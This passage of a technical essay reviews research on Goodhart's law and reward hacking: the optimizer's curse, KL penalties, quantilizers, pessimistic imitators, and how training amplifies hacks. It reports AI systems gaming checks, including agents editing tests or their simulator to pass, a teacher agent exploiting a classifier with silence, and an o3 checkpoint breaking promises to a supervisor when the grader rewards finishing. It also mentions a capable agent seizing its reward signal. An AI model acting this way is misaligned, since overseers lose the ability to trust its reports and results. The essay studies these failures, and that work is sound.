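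Gregor Betz defends something close to Jeffrey's view in *In Defence of the Value Free Ideal* (2013). He argues that scientists who are unsure can hedge, for instance by giving a range instead of a single number, until what they say is beyond reasonable doubt. But a very wide range may not help the person who has to decide.

Even if Jeffrey is right about scientists, the exchange between probability and utility is a further problem for machines. If a system cares how events turn out, its choices don't reveal its probabilities, and it may have a reason to misreport them. Tsakas's method works because the woman has no stake in whether her husband received the drug or the placebo. Scientist AI is an attempt to build a predictor with no stake in any of its answers. Its safety argument also assumes that the predictor's prior is neutral about the effects of its predictions.

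## Goodhart's law under Bayesian correction and under conditioning

Even a system with a sound prior and sound values has to choose how to use a proxy score. It can treat the score as evidence about each option's true reward and choose the option with the best estimate. Or it can assume that the score will be high and sample from the options that make this likely, as in control-as-inference methods. Both are inference, but they give different results when an option's score is so extreme that it is almost certainly an error. A system that estimates true reward can discount the score and choose another option, while a system that conditions on high scores will favor the option with the extreme score.

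### The optimizer's curse

In regressional Goodhart, the top score usually includes some luck. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that the chooser should therefore expect disappointment, even if every estimate is right on average. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives an example in which every option is worth 0 and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of three estimates averages about 0.85, so the chooser is disappointed by that much on average. With 30 options, the average disappointment is about 2. The disappointment shrinks as the true values of the options move further apart. This pattern still held after Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected an error in their original simulation.

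Smith and Winkler's cure is to put a prior on the true values, describe how accurate the estimates are, and rank the options by posterior mean. If true values are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and the noise in a score is normal with standard deviation s, the posterior mean is

score / (1 + s²)

Suppose there are 1,000 options and s is 1. The top score averages about 4.6, and the option with that score has an average true value of about 2.3. The posterior mean is half the score, so the corrected forecast is right on average. But halving every score leaves their order unchanged, so the corrected system chooses the same option as one that uses the raw scores.

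The Bayesian correction works because it conditions on what the chooser knows. An unbiased estimate is right on average for a given true value, which the chooser doesn't see. A posterior mean is right on average given the estimates the chooser does see, so it stays right on average however the chooser uses them to pick an option. This holds only if the prior and the noise model are correct.

### When some scores are noisier than others

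Shrinkage changes the choice when the scores differ in reliability. In the table, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 for option A and 2 for option B. The last column shows what happens if the system wrongly believes that B's score is as reliable as A's.

| Option | Score | Correct estimate | Estimate if noise is thought to be 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| B | 4 | 0.8 | 3.2 |

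The system chooses A if it uses the right noise levels. With the wrong noise level, it still follows Bayes' rule exactly but chooses B, expecting 3.2 and getting 0.8 on average, which is less than it would have got from A.

A large set of options makes this mistake much more likely. Suppose 900 options have a noise level of 0.5, another 100 have a noise level of 2, and the system assumes a noise level of 0.5 for all of them. The best score among the 900 averages about 3.6, and the best among the 100 about 5.6, so the winner is nearly always one of the noisier options. The system expects it to be worth about 4.5, but it is worth about 1.1 on average. A system with the right noise levels would usually choose one of the reliable options and get about 2.9. The optimizer's curse returns because the search favors the options whose noise the system has most underestimated.

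A comment on *The Optimizer's Curse and Wrong-Way Reductions* cites a similar result by Denrell and Liu (2012), that the top scorer can predictably be the wrong choice when reliability varies enough between options. Statisticians can partly estimate from the data how much to shrink the scores. *Breaking the Winner’s Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) gives each online experiment its own shrinkage factor. These factors have a prior too, so someone still has to choose how much they are likely to vary.

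### Errors with heavy tails

With normal noise, a higher score always means a higher estimate. That changes if the noise is heavy-tailed, meaning the probability of an error larger than x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows. The table compares normal noise with standard deviation 1 to Cauchy noise with scale 1, whose distribution is bell-shaped with very heavy tails. True values are again normal with mean 0 and variance 1.

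| Score | Estimated true value, normal noise | Estimated true value, Cauchy noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 50.00 | 0.02 |

Under Cauchy noise, an option that scores 2 is a better choice than one that scores 4, and a score of 100 provides almost no information. A true value near 100 is practically impossible, while an error near 100 is only rare, so the error explains the whole score. According to *Bayesian Robustness Modeling* (2006), Bruno de Finetti first observed this behavior in 1961, and Dawid (1973) established conditions under which a posterior rejects outliers in this way. If the true values are heavy-tailed and the noise is normal, an extreme score is nearly always genuine.

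This is the best case for Bayesian correction as a defense against Goodhart's law, because the system stops pursuing high scores without an explicit rule to do so. But the correction requires an accurate model of the system's errors at the extremes, where it has the least data. An error that affects one output in a million has about a 1 percent chance of appearing in a test of 10,000 outputs. A system that assumed normally distributed noise would estimate the true value of the last option at 50.

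### How a KL penalty can fail

A system that conditions on success cannot discount an implausible score, because the weight exp(r/β) always rises with the score r. Its main protection is the prior over actions, or equivalently the penalty for KL divergence from the base policy. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines when this protection is enough, treating the proxy as the sum of the true value and an error.

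Suppose the base policy produces some useless output once in a million times, and the proxy mistakenly gives it a score of one million. All other outputs score about 0. A new policy produces the output once in a thousand times and leaves the relative frequencies of the others unchanged. Its KL divergence from the base policy is

0.001 × ln(0.001/0.000001) + 0.999 × ln(0.999/0.999999) ≈ 0.0069 − 0.0010 = 0.0059 nats

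The average score rises from 1 to 1,000. A KL penalty would outweigh this gain only if the temperature β were above about 169,000. At that temperature, scoring one point higher makes a normal output only 0.0006 percent more probable, so ordinary differences in quality have almost no effect on the system's outputs. The exact posterior produces the useless output 2 percent of the time at β = 100,000 and 99.8 percent of the time at β = 50,000.

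Kwa and colleagues prove that something similar is possible whenever the base policy's scores are heavy-tailed. However high the target for the average score and however small the KL allowance, some policy meets the target within the allowance. To construct it, they choose a threshold t and raise the probability of scoring above t to c/t, for some constant c. This adds at least about c to the average score. The KL cost is at most roughly

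(c/t) × ln(1/P(score > t))

With heavy tails, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the policy's divergence from the base policy approaches zero as t rises. If the true value is light-tailed, such a small change can hardly move its average from the base policy's level, even as the proxy score grows without limit.

They call this catastrophic Goodhart, although they prove that optimization can be useless, not that it must be harmful. They also prove only that such policies exist, and training might not find them. The result is still a serious problem for the inference reading of KL-regularized RL. The posterior requires a finite normalizing constant Z, the average of exp(r/β) under the base policy. For heavy-tailed scores this average is infinite at every temperature, so the posterior does not exist. A real chatbot has a finite set of possible replies, so Z is finite, but a few extreme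 errors can dominate it.

The same trick gains little when the tails are light. If the scores are normal with a standard deviation of 1, outputs in the top millionth score about 5, and making them a thousand times as common raises the average score by only about 0.005. Shifting the whole distribution upward by the same KL divergence, 0.0059 nats, would raise the average by 0.11.

If the error is also independent of the true value, conditioning does surprisingly well. The weight for an output with true value V and error X is

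exp((V + X)/β) = exp(V/β) × exp(X/β)

The second factor has the same average whatever V is, so it cancels out of the distribution of V. As long as these averages are finite, the true value has the same distribution as if the system had received the true reward at the same temperature. The error accounts for some of the KL divergence but does no other harm. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the true value has no upper limit, its average then grows without limit as β falls.

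A designer can avoid catastrophic Goodhart by using a bounded reward. Reinforcement learning on Atari games, for example, often clips each reward to the range from −1 to 1. But clipping can introduce a new error if the true reward is heavy-tailed. A stock-trading agent with clipped profits would receive the same penalty for a large loss as for ruin.

### Thresholds and quantilizers

Kwa and colleagues obtain similar results, under slightly stricter conditions, for a system that keeps only outputs whose proxy score exceeds a threshold. When the error is independent of the true value and has a much heavier tail, raising the threshold eventually brings the average true value back toward its level with no threshold. In the Cauchy example, the average true value is about 0.1 for options that score at least 10 and about 0.01 for those that score at least 100. The estimating system would choose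 an option with a score near 2. The two systems can share the same correct model of the error and still choose differently, because only the estimating system uses the model to decide which scores are best.

Stopping at a moderate threshold limits the damage. Jessica Taylor proposed this in *Quantilizers* (2016) as an alternative to maximization. A quantilizer ranks the base policy's outputs by proxy score, keeps the top fraction q, and samples from those outputs in proportion to their base probabilities. It is therefore a base policy conditioned on a score in the top q. Restricting a distribution to a set of probability q can multiply the probability of any output by at most 1/q. For any harm that is never negative, this gives

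average harm under the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × average harm under the base policy

The bound holds for any errors in the proxy, including heavy-tailed errors and errors that are worst where the output is most harmful. If the base policy causes a disaster one time in a million, a quantilizer with q = 0.001 causes one at most one time in a thousand. The quantilizer's KL divergence from the base policy is ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats. A maximizer allowed the same divergence could produce the disastrous output about 55 percent of the time, because a KL limit restricts only the average change in log probability, and the maximizer can concentrate that change on one output.

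Some penalties fall between the two. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) reports earlier work that showed best-of-n sampling overoptimizes when n is large and the reward model's error is fixed, and that proposed the χ² divergence as a remedy. This divergence is the average, under the base policy, of the squared relative change in each output's probability. In the example with the useless output, it is about 1.0, compared with 0.0059 for the KL divergence. Limiting χ² also limits the average score, which can rise by at most the square root of χ² times the standard deviation of the base policy's scores. This bound is useful when the standard deviation is moderate, but in the example the standard deviation is about 1,000.

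Quantilizers do not guarantee that the chosen outputs are good. With normal noise of standard deviation 1, sampling from the top 1 percent gives an average true value of 1.9, not far below the 2.3 from taking the best of 1,000, but with Cauchy noise the same sampling gives 0.03. The harm bound also weakens if the system quantilizes each step separately. Over ten steps with q = 0.1, a particular sequence of actions can become ten billion times as likely as under the base policy. The bound is also relative to the base policy, so it gives little protection if that policy is often harmful.

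### What researchers have measured

Whether these theorems matter for today's chatbots depends on the tails of the distribution of scores from real reward models. Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, a small one based on Pythia 1.4B and a medium one called Starling 7B-alpha. They used each model to score 30,000 random sequences of tokens (word fragments), and also used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by the chatbot Llama 7B-chat. The scores looked approximately normal for Pythia on random tokens and for Starling on the chatbot's texts. The result for Starling on random tokens was ambiguous.

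Random samples rarely reach the extreme tail, so they also ran an automated search for token sequences that Starling would score highly. A policy that produced the best sequence in 1 percent of its outputs would be 13.35 nats from the chatbot, but its average score would be only about 0.026 higher. This is far from a gain of 1,000 points for 0.006 nats. The evidence favors light tails, though the search covered a tiny part of the more than 10^2000 possible sequences, and the tail of the error may not show in the total score.

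In 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton found overoptimization, which should not happen if errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality. They trained proxy reward models on labels from a larger "gold" reward model, which stood in for human raters. As optimization increased, the gold reward first rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence and then stalled or fell. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors depend on quality, because outputs that exploit a reward model's mistakes also tend to be bad. They conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why training on human ratings has worked as well as it has.

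Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, add the amount of training data to this picture. In their model, the true rewards of possible responses are independent and normal with standard deviation σ, M is the number of comparisons used for training, and p is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. They prove that a policy within K nats of the base policy can improve the average true reward by at most

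σ √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

The first limit is the square-root law. Raising the average of a normal distribution by δ standard deviations requires at least δ²/2 nats, so 2 nats allow a gain of at most two standard deviations and 8 nats allow at most four. The second limit applies because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the system has no data on the rest. If p is 0.001, the data allow a gain of at most 1.3 standard deviations with 600 comparisons and 3.6 with 300,000. In the latter case, going beyond 6.4 nats can't raise the limit.

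One step of the proof connects this result to the optimizer's curse. To show that a policy can come close to the limit, Aouad and colleagues use the posterior mean of the true reward as the proxy. The predicted reward is then correct on average for every policy the proxy could lead to, so optimizing further may stop helping but does no harm. With real reward models, the true reward peaks and then declines under further optimization because these models are not posterior means under a correct model.

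Their experiments used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they ran best-of-n sampling with n up to 8,192, which is about 8 nats of KL divergence, and recorded the highest gold reward. With the smallest proxy, a formula based on √(ln M) explained 99.2 percent of the variation in these peaks, compared with 99.0 percent for ln M, 80.3 percent for √M and 57.1 percent for M. Adding noise that reversed about a third of the labels made the fit slightly worse.

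More data allows more optimization, but the amount it allows grows slowly. Aouad and colleagues located each peak by measuring the gold reward, which a developer who relies on human ratings can't do. Their law predicts when to stop optimizing, but they don't report how steeply the gold reward falls after that point.

### When errors depend on true value

The favorable theorems rely heavily on the error being independent of the true value, an assumption that is easily violated. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, true values are normal with variance 1, and the proxy is perfectly accurate except for options with a true value between −1 and 1, which have normal noise with variance 4. The error is light-tailed and averages zero at every true value. But an option outside that range needs a very rare true value to score 10, while one inside it needs only a moderately rare error. Nearly everything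 above a high threshold therefore has a true value between −1 and 1, so the average true value levels off as the threshold rises.

Majka and El-Mhamdi work out what happens when the goal and the error are jointly normal and correlated. If the goal has variance a, the error has variance b and their covariance is c, the average goal above a high threshold m is approximately

m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

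When the goal has variance a = 1 and the error has variance b = 0.5, the multiplier is 0.67 if they are independent, 0.61 if their covariance c is 0.4, and 0.86 if c is −0.4. The paper concludes that dependence doesn't change the nature of the effect, since the goal still rises with the proxy. But it assumes that the goal varies more than the error. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, the multiplier is −0.25, so pushing the proxy up pushes the goal down.

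This last case is less alarming than it looks because the score already correlates negatively with the goal before anyone optimizes it. It therefore wouldn't count as a proxy under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, and a Bayesian who knew the covariance would choose low scores. Joint normality also means that the proxy and the goal have the same linear relationship everywhere, so the model can't represent a proxy that works in ordinary conditions but fails in extreme ones, such as average speed in the traffic simulator.

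Their heavy-tailed example can represent such a failure. Suppose the goal follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 1 and a minimum of 0, and large errors are most likely when the goal is close to 0. Above a threshold m, the average goal is then roughly 1/m^(b−1), where b is now a number above 2 that sets how quickly the error's tail falls. At a threshold of 10, this average is 0.01 for b = 3 and 0.001 for b = 4. The lighter tail gives the lower average, so when the error depends on the goal, the heaviness of the tail alone doesn't reliably indicate the danger.

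### A fixed objective and a very capable agent

A proxy can also fail without any extreme scores. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026), the true reward always lies between −1 and 1. An agent knows its environment perfectly and maximizes a fixed proxy that scores only outcomes, not the actions that led to them. Most outcomes are nearly worthless to people. Simple or random behavior is fairly safe because it changes little, while a capable agent can bring about outcomes far from anything familiar. In one example, an agent managing a power grid to reduce outages relaxes the thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, then alters the simulator that tests its code.

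Marklund and colleagues prove a lower bound on how much information about the true reward the proxy must contain to avoid catastrophe. The bound is the product of 1/p and a number that grows as safe outcomes become rarer. Here p is the highest probability with which a capable agent could achieve any particular outcome, averaged over possible environments. The agent needs many safe alternatives because most will turn out to be unreachable.

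The bound can be large or small. Suppose the safety threshold is an average true reward of 0.5, the paper's measure of what an unrelated objective would achieve is 0.001, and p is one in a million. The bound is then about four million bits, or half a megabyte, which is easy to supply. Marklund and colleagues have much larger numbers in mind, with terabytes needed to describe one outcome and millions or billions of alternatives. Their main theorem assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one outcome is bad gives no information about similar ones. A second theorem allows perfect generalization within groups of outcomes but none between groups. People's values have far more structure than that, so nobody knows how large the bound is for a real system.

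The proof covers a proxy that is already a posterior mean of the true reward given the designer's information, so this kind of Bayesian correction isn't enough. But the agent knows which outcome each policy leads to and ignores the evidence this gives about the true reward. In this model, the outcomes of simple policies tend to be better than outcomes in general. A fully Bayesian agent would use that fact when judging its plans, and because it could always choose a simple policy, it could not do worse on average than simple behavior would. It would need a correct joint prior over environments and rewards, which is harder to write than a reward function.

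Limiting optimization can also help. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition, even a small amount of information allows some proxy and some strength of KL penalty to beat uninformed behavior, though the theorem doesn't provide a method for finding either.

### Protection against each form of Goodhart's law

The methods protect against different variants of Goodhart's law in Manheim and Garrabrant's classification. The table covers the case where a designer applies each method to outputs from a known base policy.

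| Form | Estimate, then choose | KL penalty | Quantilizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Corrects it if the noise levels are right | Leaves it, with little harm if errors are independent and light-tailed | Leaves it |
| Extremal | Corrects it if the error model is right at the extremes | Limits it if errors are light-tailed | Limits harm to 1/q times the base rate |
| Causal | Corrects it if the model includes the effect of actions on the measure | Makes tampering costly only if the base policy rarely does it | Limits harm to 1/q times the base rate |
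| Adversarial | Corrects it if the model anticipates manipulation | Gives no protection once an adversary can influence the base policy | Same weakness |

The cobra bounty shows why the adversarial form of Goodhart's law is hard for an estimator. Before the bounty, the number of dead cobras might have been good evidence of how many people had hunted in the wild. Once people start breeding cobras, the noise level the estimator assumed for that evidence is wrong, and the breeders have a reason to hide this.

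In the causal form, the outcome depends mostly on the base policy. Suppose a coding agent can pass its tests either by fixing the program or by editing the tests. If the base policy edits the tests once in 10,000 attempts, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 edits them at most once in 100 attempts. If the base policy edits them once in 50 attempts, those attempts could fill the whole top 1 percent, and the quantilizer could edit the tests every time.

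## Reward hacking inherited from a learned prior

The protection that a quantilizer or a KL penalty offers depends on how often the base policy misbehaves. For a language model, the base policy is a neural network trained on human text. It can reproduce bad behavior from that text, and it has to extrapolate what people would do in situations the text never covered.

### What the exact posterior keeps

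Suppose a checker gives a reward of 1 to every answer it accepts and 0 to the rest, and it accepts one wrong answer, a hack. The exact KL-regularized optimum multiplies the base probability of every accepted answer by the same weight, e^(1/β). The right answer and the hack therefore keep the same relative odds as under the base policy, whatever the temperature β.

| Policy | Right answer | Hack | Rejected answers | Hacks among accepted answers |
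|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 30% | 5% | 65% | 14.3% |
| Posterior at β = 0.5 | 68.5% | 11.4% | 20.1% | 14.3% |
| Posterior as β approaches 0 | 85.7% | 14.3% | 0% | 14.3% |

*Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) describes the exact optimum as a filter, because it lets accepted answers through without changing their relative proportions. Hacks still become more frequent overall, almost three times as common in the table, because the rejected answers' probability goes to all the accepted answers, including hacks.

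Pooling the results from several prompts can also make the mix worse. Suppose the checker accepts 80 percent of the base policy's answers to an easy prompt, and 5 percent of those are hacks. On a hard prompt it accepts 10 percent, and half of those are hacks. Hacks make up 10 percent of all accepted answers before training. Once the checker accepts every answer to both prompts, hacks make up 27.5 percent, although the share on each prompt has not changed. Li and colleagues therefore measure the share of hacks on each prompt and average the results.

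### Why shared parameters change the mix

Real training adjusts a network in small steps, often with little or no KL penalty, and uses the same parameters for every prompt. To see how far this departs from the filter, Li and colleagues built a task small enough to compute the probability of every possible answer. The 64 prompts are multiplications of two digits from 2 to 9, and the answer is one of 100 two-digit strings. The checker accepts the correct product and one wrong string per prompt, so the number of mistakes it can make is fixed. The researchers could still vary how many prompts shared the same wrong string.

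The base model was a small transformer that gave the correct product 44.1 percent of the time, and its hack share was 0.128. An exact posterior would have kept that share. After training, the share was 0.025 ± 0.005 when each wrong string worked on only one prompt and 0.160 ± 0.050 when a single string worked on all 64. Accuracy was 97.4 percent in the first case and 84.0 percent in the second.

The cause is that a training step on one prompt also changes the answers to the others. The algorithm compares each answer's reward with the average reward V for that prompt. A prompt that accepts the wrong string pushes its probability up in proportion to 1 − V, and a prompt that rejects it pushes the probability down in proportion to V. If the string is equally likely on every prompt and all prompts affect the shared parameters equally, the net push is proportional to

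(prompts that accept it) × (1 − V) − (prompts that reject it) × V

When V is 0.5, a string that works on one prompt gets a net push of 0.5 − 31.5 = −31, and one that works on 48 prompts gets 24 − 8 = +16. When V reaches 0.9, the second string's net push is 4.8 − 14.4 = −9.6, so training can first encourage a hack and later suppress it. Only a string that works on every prompt never gets a negative net push. This formula covers one of several effects, and Li and colleagues found that the others were about as large, so it indicates a direction but can't predict the final share.

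A control experiment supports the explanation. When each prompt had its own copy of the transformer, the hack share no longer depended on how many prompts accepted the same string. When every prompt accepted the same string, the separate copies reached 95.9 percent accuracy. They didn't match the exact posterior either, because ordinary policy-gradient training favors whichever accepted answer is already more probable.

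The size of the training steps greatly affects how much the hack share changes from the base model, as the table shows. The change would be zero for an exact posterior. Adam is a standard optimizer, and GRPO is the reinforcement learning algorithm from the earlier mathematics experiments.

| Training method | Wrong string works on one prompt | Wrong string works on all prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Adam, step size 0.001 | −0.104 | +0.028 |
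| Adam, step size 0.003 | −0.098 | +0.600 |
| GRPO with sampled answers | −0.103 | +0.663 |

The increase to 0.160 is weak evidence of amplification on its own. Ten runs that differed only in their random seeds ended with hack shares from 0.02 to 0.56, and their median of 0.11 was below the base model's share. At a step size of 0.003, all ten runs amplified the universal hack. At 0.01, training amplified even the hacks that worked on only one prompt, and accuracy fell to 27.5 percent. At every step size where training converged, hacks did better when they worked on more prompts.

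A stronger KL penalty brings the model back toward the exact posterior, which isn't always an improvement. In the single-prompt case, a penalty weight of 0.3 returned the hack share to the base model's level and cut accuracy from 97.8 to 82.1 percent. Preserving the prior's mix of right answers and hacks helps only if that mix is better than the one training would reach without the penalty.

These findings also affect which of a checker's mistakes engineers should fix first. Li and colleagues compared two repairs that each removed 64 mistakes, so an audit that only counted errors would have rated them equally. One repair removed a wrong string that the checker had accepted on every prompt, and the other removed a different wrong string for each prompt. At the smaller step size, accuracy after training was 98.7 percent with the first repair and 90.9 percent with the second. At the larger step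 size, the gap was 38 points.

The experiment used a transformer with about 100,000 parameters, and the hacks were two-digit strings that the researchers had planted in the base model's training data. In a language model, a shared hack would be something like editing the test file, which works on most coding tasks. Li and colleagues suggest that this difference could explain why some earlier studies found that reinforcement learning amplifies hacking while others found that models merely inherit it, but they haven't tested the idea on those models.

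### An imitator cannot rule out what it has never seen

A base policy can also be dangerous even if the people it learned from never misbehave. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) starts from the fact that KL divergence depends on direction. Training an imitator makes D(people‖imitator) small, so the imitator gives reasonable probability to whatever people do. But safety requires the agent to avoid what people would never do, which means D(agent‖people) must be small.

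Suppose the demonstrators never delete a customer's files, but the imitator assigns a 1 percent probability to their doing so. The demonstrators' KL divergence from the imitator is only about 0.01 nats. An agent that always deletes the files has a divergence of ln 100, or about 4.6 nats, from the imitator, which is within a moderate KL budget, but an infinite divergence from the demonstrators.

A careful Bayesian imitator will always leave openings like this, according to the paper's main theorem. The theorem assumes an idealized imitator whose hypotheses are all the computer programs that could predict the demonstrators. Each program's prior probability halves with every extra bit of length, so simpler explanations start out more probable.

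1. Choose some event that has never happened before and is simple to describe.
2. Take any program that predicts the demonstrators. Write a second program that makes the same predictions until the event occurs, and from then on predicts a policy that scores almost as high as possible on the agent's flawed objective.
3. The second program needs only a few more instructions, to recognize the event, compute the objective and search for a good policy. If these take Δ extra bits, its prior probability is at least 2^−Δ times that of the first.
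4. Until the event occurs, both programs predict the data equally well, so the evidence cannot change the ratio between them.
5. When the event does occur, the imitator still gives the high-scoring policy a weight of at least about 2^−Δ. An agent can therefore adopt that policy for a KL cost of at most about 0.69Δ nats.

If the extra instructions took 100 bits, for example, the agent's total penalty would be at most about 69 nats, however long it acted. Over a million words of output, that averages about 0.00007 nats per word.

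The fourth step repeats the problem of Alice's lava weight. More demonstrations cover some of the simple unprecedented events, but new ones keep occurring. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which still encounter unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

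This failure requires only a flawed objective whose highest scores come from harmful behavior, whereas the one that Kwa and colleagues describe requires heavy-tailed errors in the reward. Cohen and colleagues think that condition is plausible for a capable agent, which might get the most reward by taking control of the reward signal. They also show that limiting KL divergence is better than limiting total variation distance, which directly measures the difference between two sets of probabilities. With a limit on total variation distance, the only actions that become more likely are those that maximize the flawed objective, even when the base policy copies the demonstrators perfectly.

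By the theorem, such a policy exists within the KL budget, but training might not find it. No real system can run the idealized imitator, because it would have to consider every program. But an ordinary language model also learns by making D(data‖model) small, so it should have a milder version of the same weakness.

### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues looked for that weakness in Mixtral, an open language model. One copy played a student. The teacher was an agent trained with reinforcement learning, with Mixtral as its base policy. After each of the student's replies, the agent received a reward based on an automatic classifier's rating of how positive the reply was. The researchers gave the agent a fixed KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation, instead of a penalty. A 10-nat budget is enough for the agent to always produce a behavior that the base model shows once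 in 22,000 conversations, and 20 nats is enough for one that appears once in 485 million.

With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing too, and the classifier gave its empty reply the neutral score of 0.5. The agent also switched from double to single spacing to fit more of these exchanges into the conversation. It used most of its budget in the first few turns, since the base model is likely to continue a silence once it has seen a few empty lines. With 10 nats, the agent could only partly establish the pattern.

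GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of transcripts. It chose the untrained base model's teaching over the 20-nat agent's in 88.7 percent of cases and over the 10-nat agent's in 84.7 percent. It chose the 10-nat agent's teaching over the 20-nat agent's in 82.3 percent.

In longer conversations with the same KL budget, empty replies were about as frequent as in shorter ones when the budget was 10 nats and more frequent when it was 20, even though the average divergence per word was lower. A developer who monitors KL divergence per word could therefore miss a change that lasts for the rest of the conversation.

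Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering a student with silence. If they are right, this behavior is more likely under the base model than among people, as the theorem would suggest. However, they didn't measure the human rate, and they had only three agents at each budget after discarding a fourth 10-nat agent that had learned too little. The theorem also relies on reward-seeking plans being simple because a short program can search for them. The experiment doesn't test this, because silence is simple for reasons unrelated to its high reward.

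### An imitator that asks for help

The paper's remedy is a pessimistic imitator from earlier work by Cohen, Hutter and Neel Nanda. It keeps the demonstrator models with the most posterior weight and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns it. The table shows three such models, equally weighted, for an assistant that handles old files.

| Action | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average | Lowest |
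|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Archive | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.5 |
| Rename | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.33 | 0.3 |
| Delete | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.07 | 0 |

A Bayesian imitator uses the average, so an agent could delete the files every time with a KL divergence of 2.7 nats from the imitator. The pessimistic imitator gives deletion a probability of zero, so an agent under any finite KL limit can never delete them. The pessimistic imitator's probabilities add up to only 0.8, and with the remaining probability of 0.2 it asks a person what to do.

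The pessimistic imitator never gives an action more probability than the demonstrators would, as long as the true model of the demonstrators is among those it keeps. In that case, any agent within a given KL budget of the imitator is also within that budget of the demonstrators. Cohen and colleagues describe this as replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do". As in the experiments on uncertain rewards, the protection comes from applying a worst-case rule to the posterior.

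To get this guarantee, a designer has to set a threshold α that determines how many models the imitator keeps. If α is less than δ times the true model's prior probability, then with probability at least 1 − δ the imitator never drops the true model. For example, if that prior probability is one in a million and the designer accepts a 1 percent risk of failure, α must be below 10⁻⁸. But the designer doesn't know the true model's prior probability, and with a smaller α the imitator keeps more models, each with a veto, so it asks for help more often.

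The requests become rarer over time, but there can still be many of them. The earlier work proves that the cubes of the probabilities of asking have a finite sum. A probability of 1/√t at step t would satisfy this condition and produce about 2,000 requests in the first million steps. Someone also has to decide how the agent's objective treats a request. Scoring an interrupted task as zero encourages the agent to act whenever its budget allows.

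Nobody has tested this imitator on a language model, because computing it exactly is intractable and researchers don't have a good approximation. An ensemble of networks might approximate it well enough, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to rely on one where mistakes could be catastrophic, unless there is a strong argument that it covers all the relevant possibilities. They also accept that an agent tied this closely to human behavior would achieve less than a superhuman system could. The method excludes only what the demonstrators never do, so it would not remove a hack they sometimes use.

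### What reward training selects for

The filter describes answers to prompts that the checker scores, but training also changes general habits, which the model carries into situations where nobody scores it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tracks such habits with the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology that relates the spread of a trait to its correlation with success. In a small simulated policy, traits that accompanied good actions became more common even though the reward function did not include them.

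Suppose that in 10 percent of its attempts a model reasons about what the grader will check, and that these attempts pass 60 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent for the rest. Then 14 percent of the passing attempts include this reasoning. If the habit gives the same advantage on ten kinds of task and carries over from each to the next, its odds are multiplied by 1.5 ten times, and its share of passing attempts rises to 86 percent. An equally common trick that gives this advantage on only one kind of task stays at 14 percent.

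*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model, in which reward-seeking can start out very rare and still come to dominate if the training tasks are varied enough. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* compares this kind of selection to Bayesian updating, with a prior over patterns of thought. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues present a formal version, introducing a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common and testing it on different models and training pipelines.

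Reward-seeking is hard to test for because, when a grader rewards helpful behavior, a model that optimizes for the grader's approval behaves the same as one that optimizes for helping users. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separate the two by changing what a model believes. They train two copies of the model on invented articles, memos and transcripts. The first copy's documents describe a grader that rewards one style of code and users who prefer another, and the second copy's documents reverse those preferences. If both copies write in the style their grader supposedly rewards, the model is following the grader.

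They applied this method to four stages of an OpenAI o3 training run that included no safety training. On average across 14 coding evaluations, later versions sided more strongly with the grader when it conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. Their choices changed little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader. The trend toward the grader was clear on two of the four main evaluations and mixed on the other two.

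Another test measured honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but it could finish its task only by using that tool. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

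The late version was already breaking promises at close to the 87 percent rate before it saw any of the documents, so the documents didn't teach it to do so. It mostly stopped when it came to believe that the grader rewarded honesty. A developer who saw only the 9 percent rate might conclude that the model was honest.

Two checks suggest that the method measures what it should. Højmark and colleagues trained models to please a particular authority, and the method identified that authority in nearly every comparison, though a model trained to please users still leaned slightly toward the grader on three of four evaluations. They also tested models that another organization had trained to hack their rewards. This training raised the average shift toward the grader's preferred style from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

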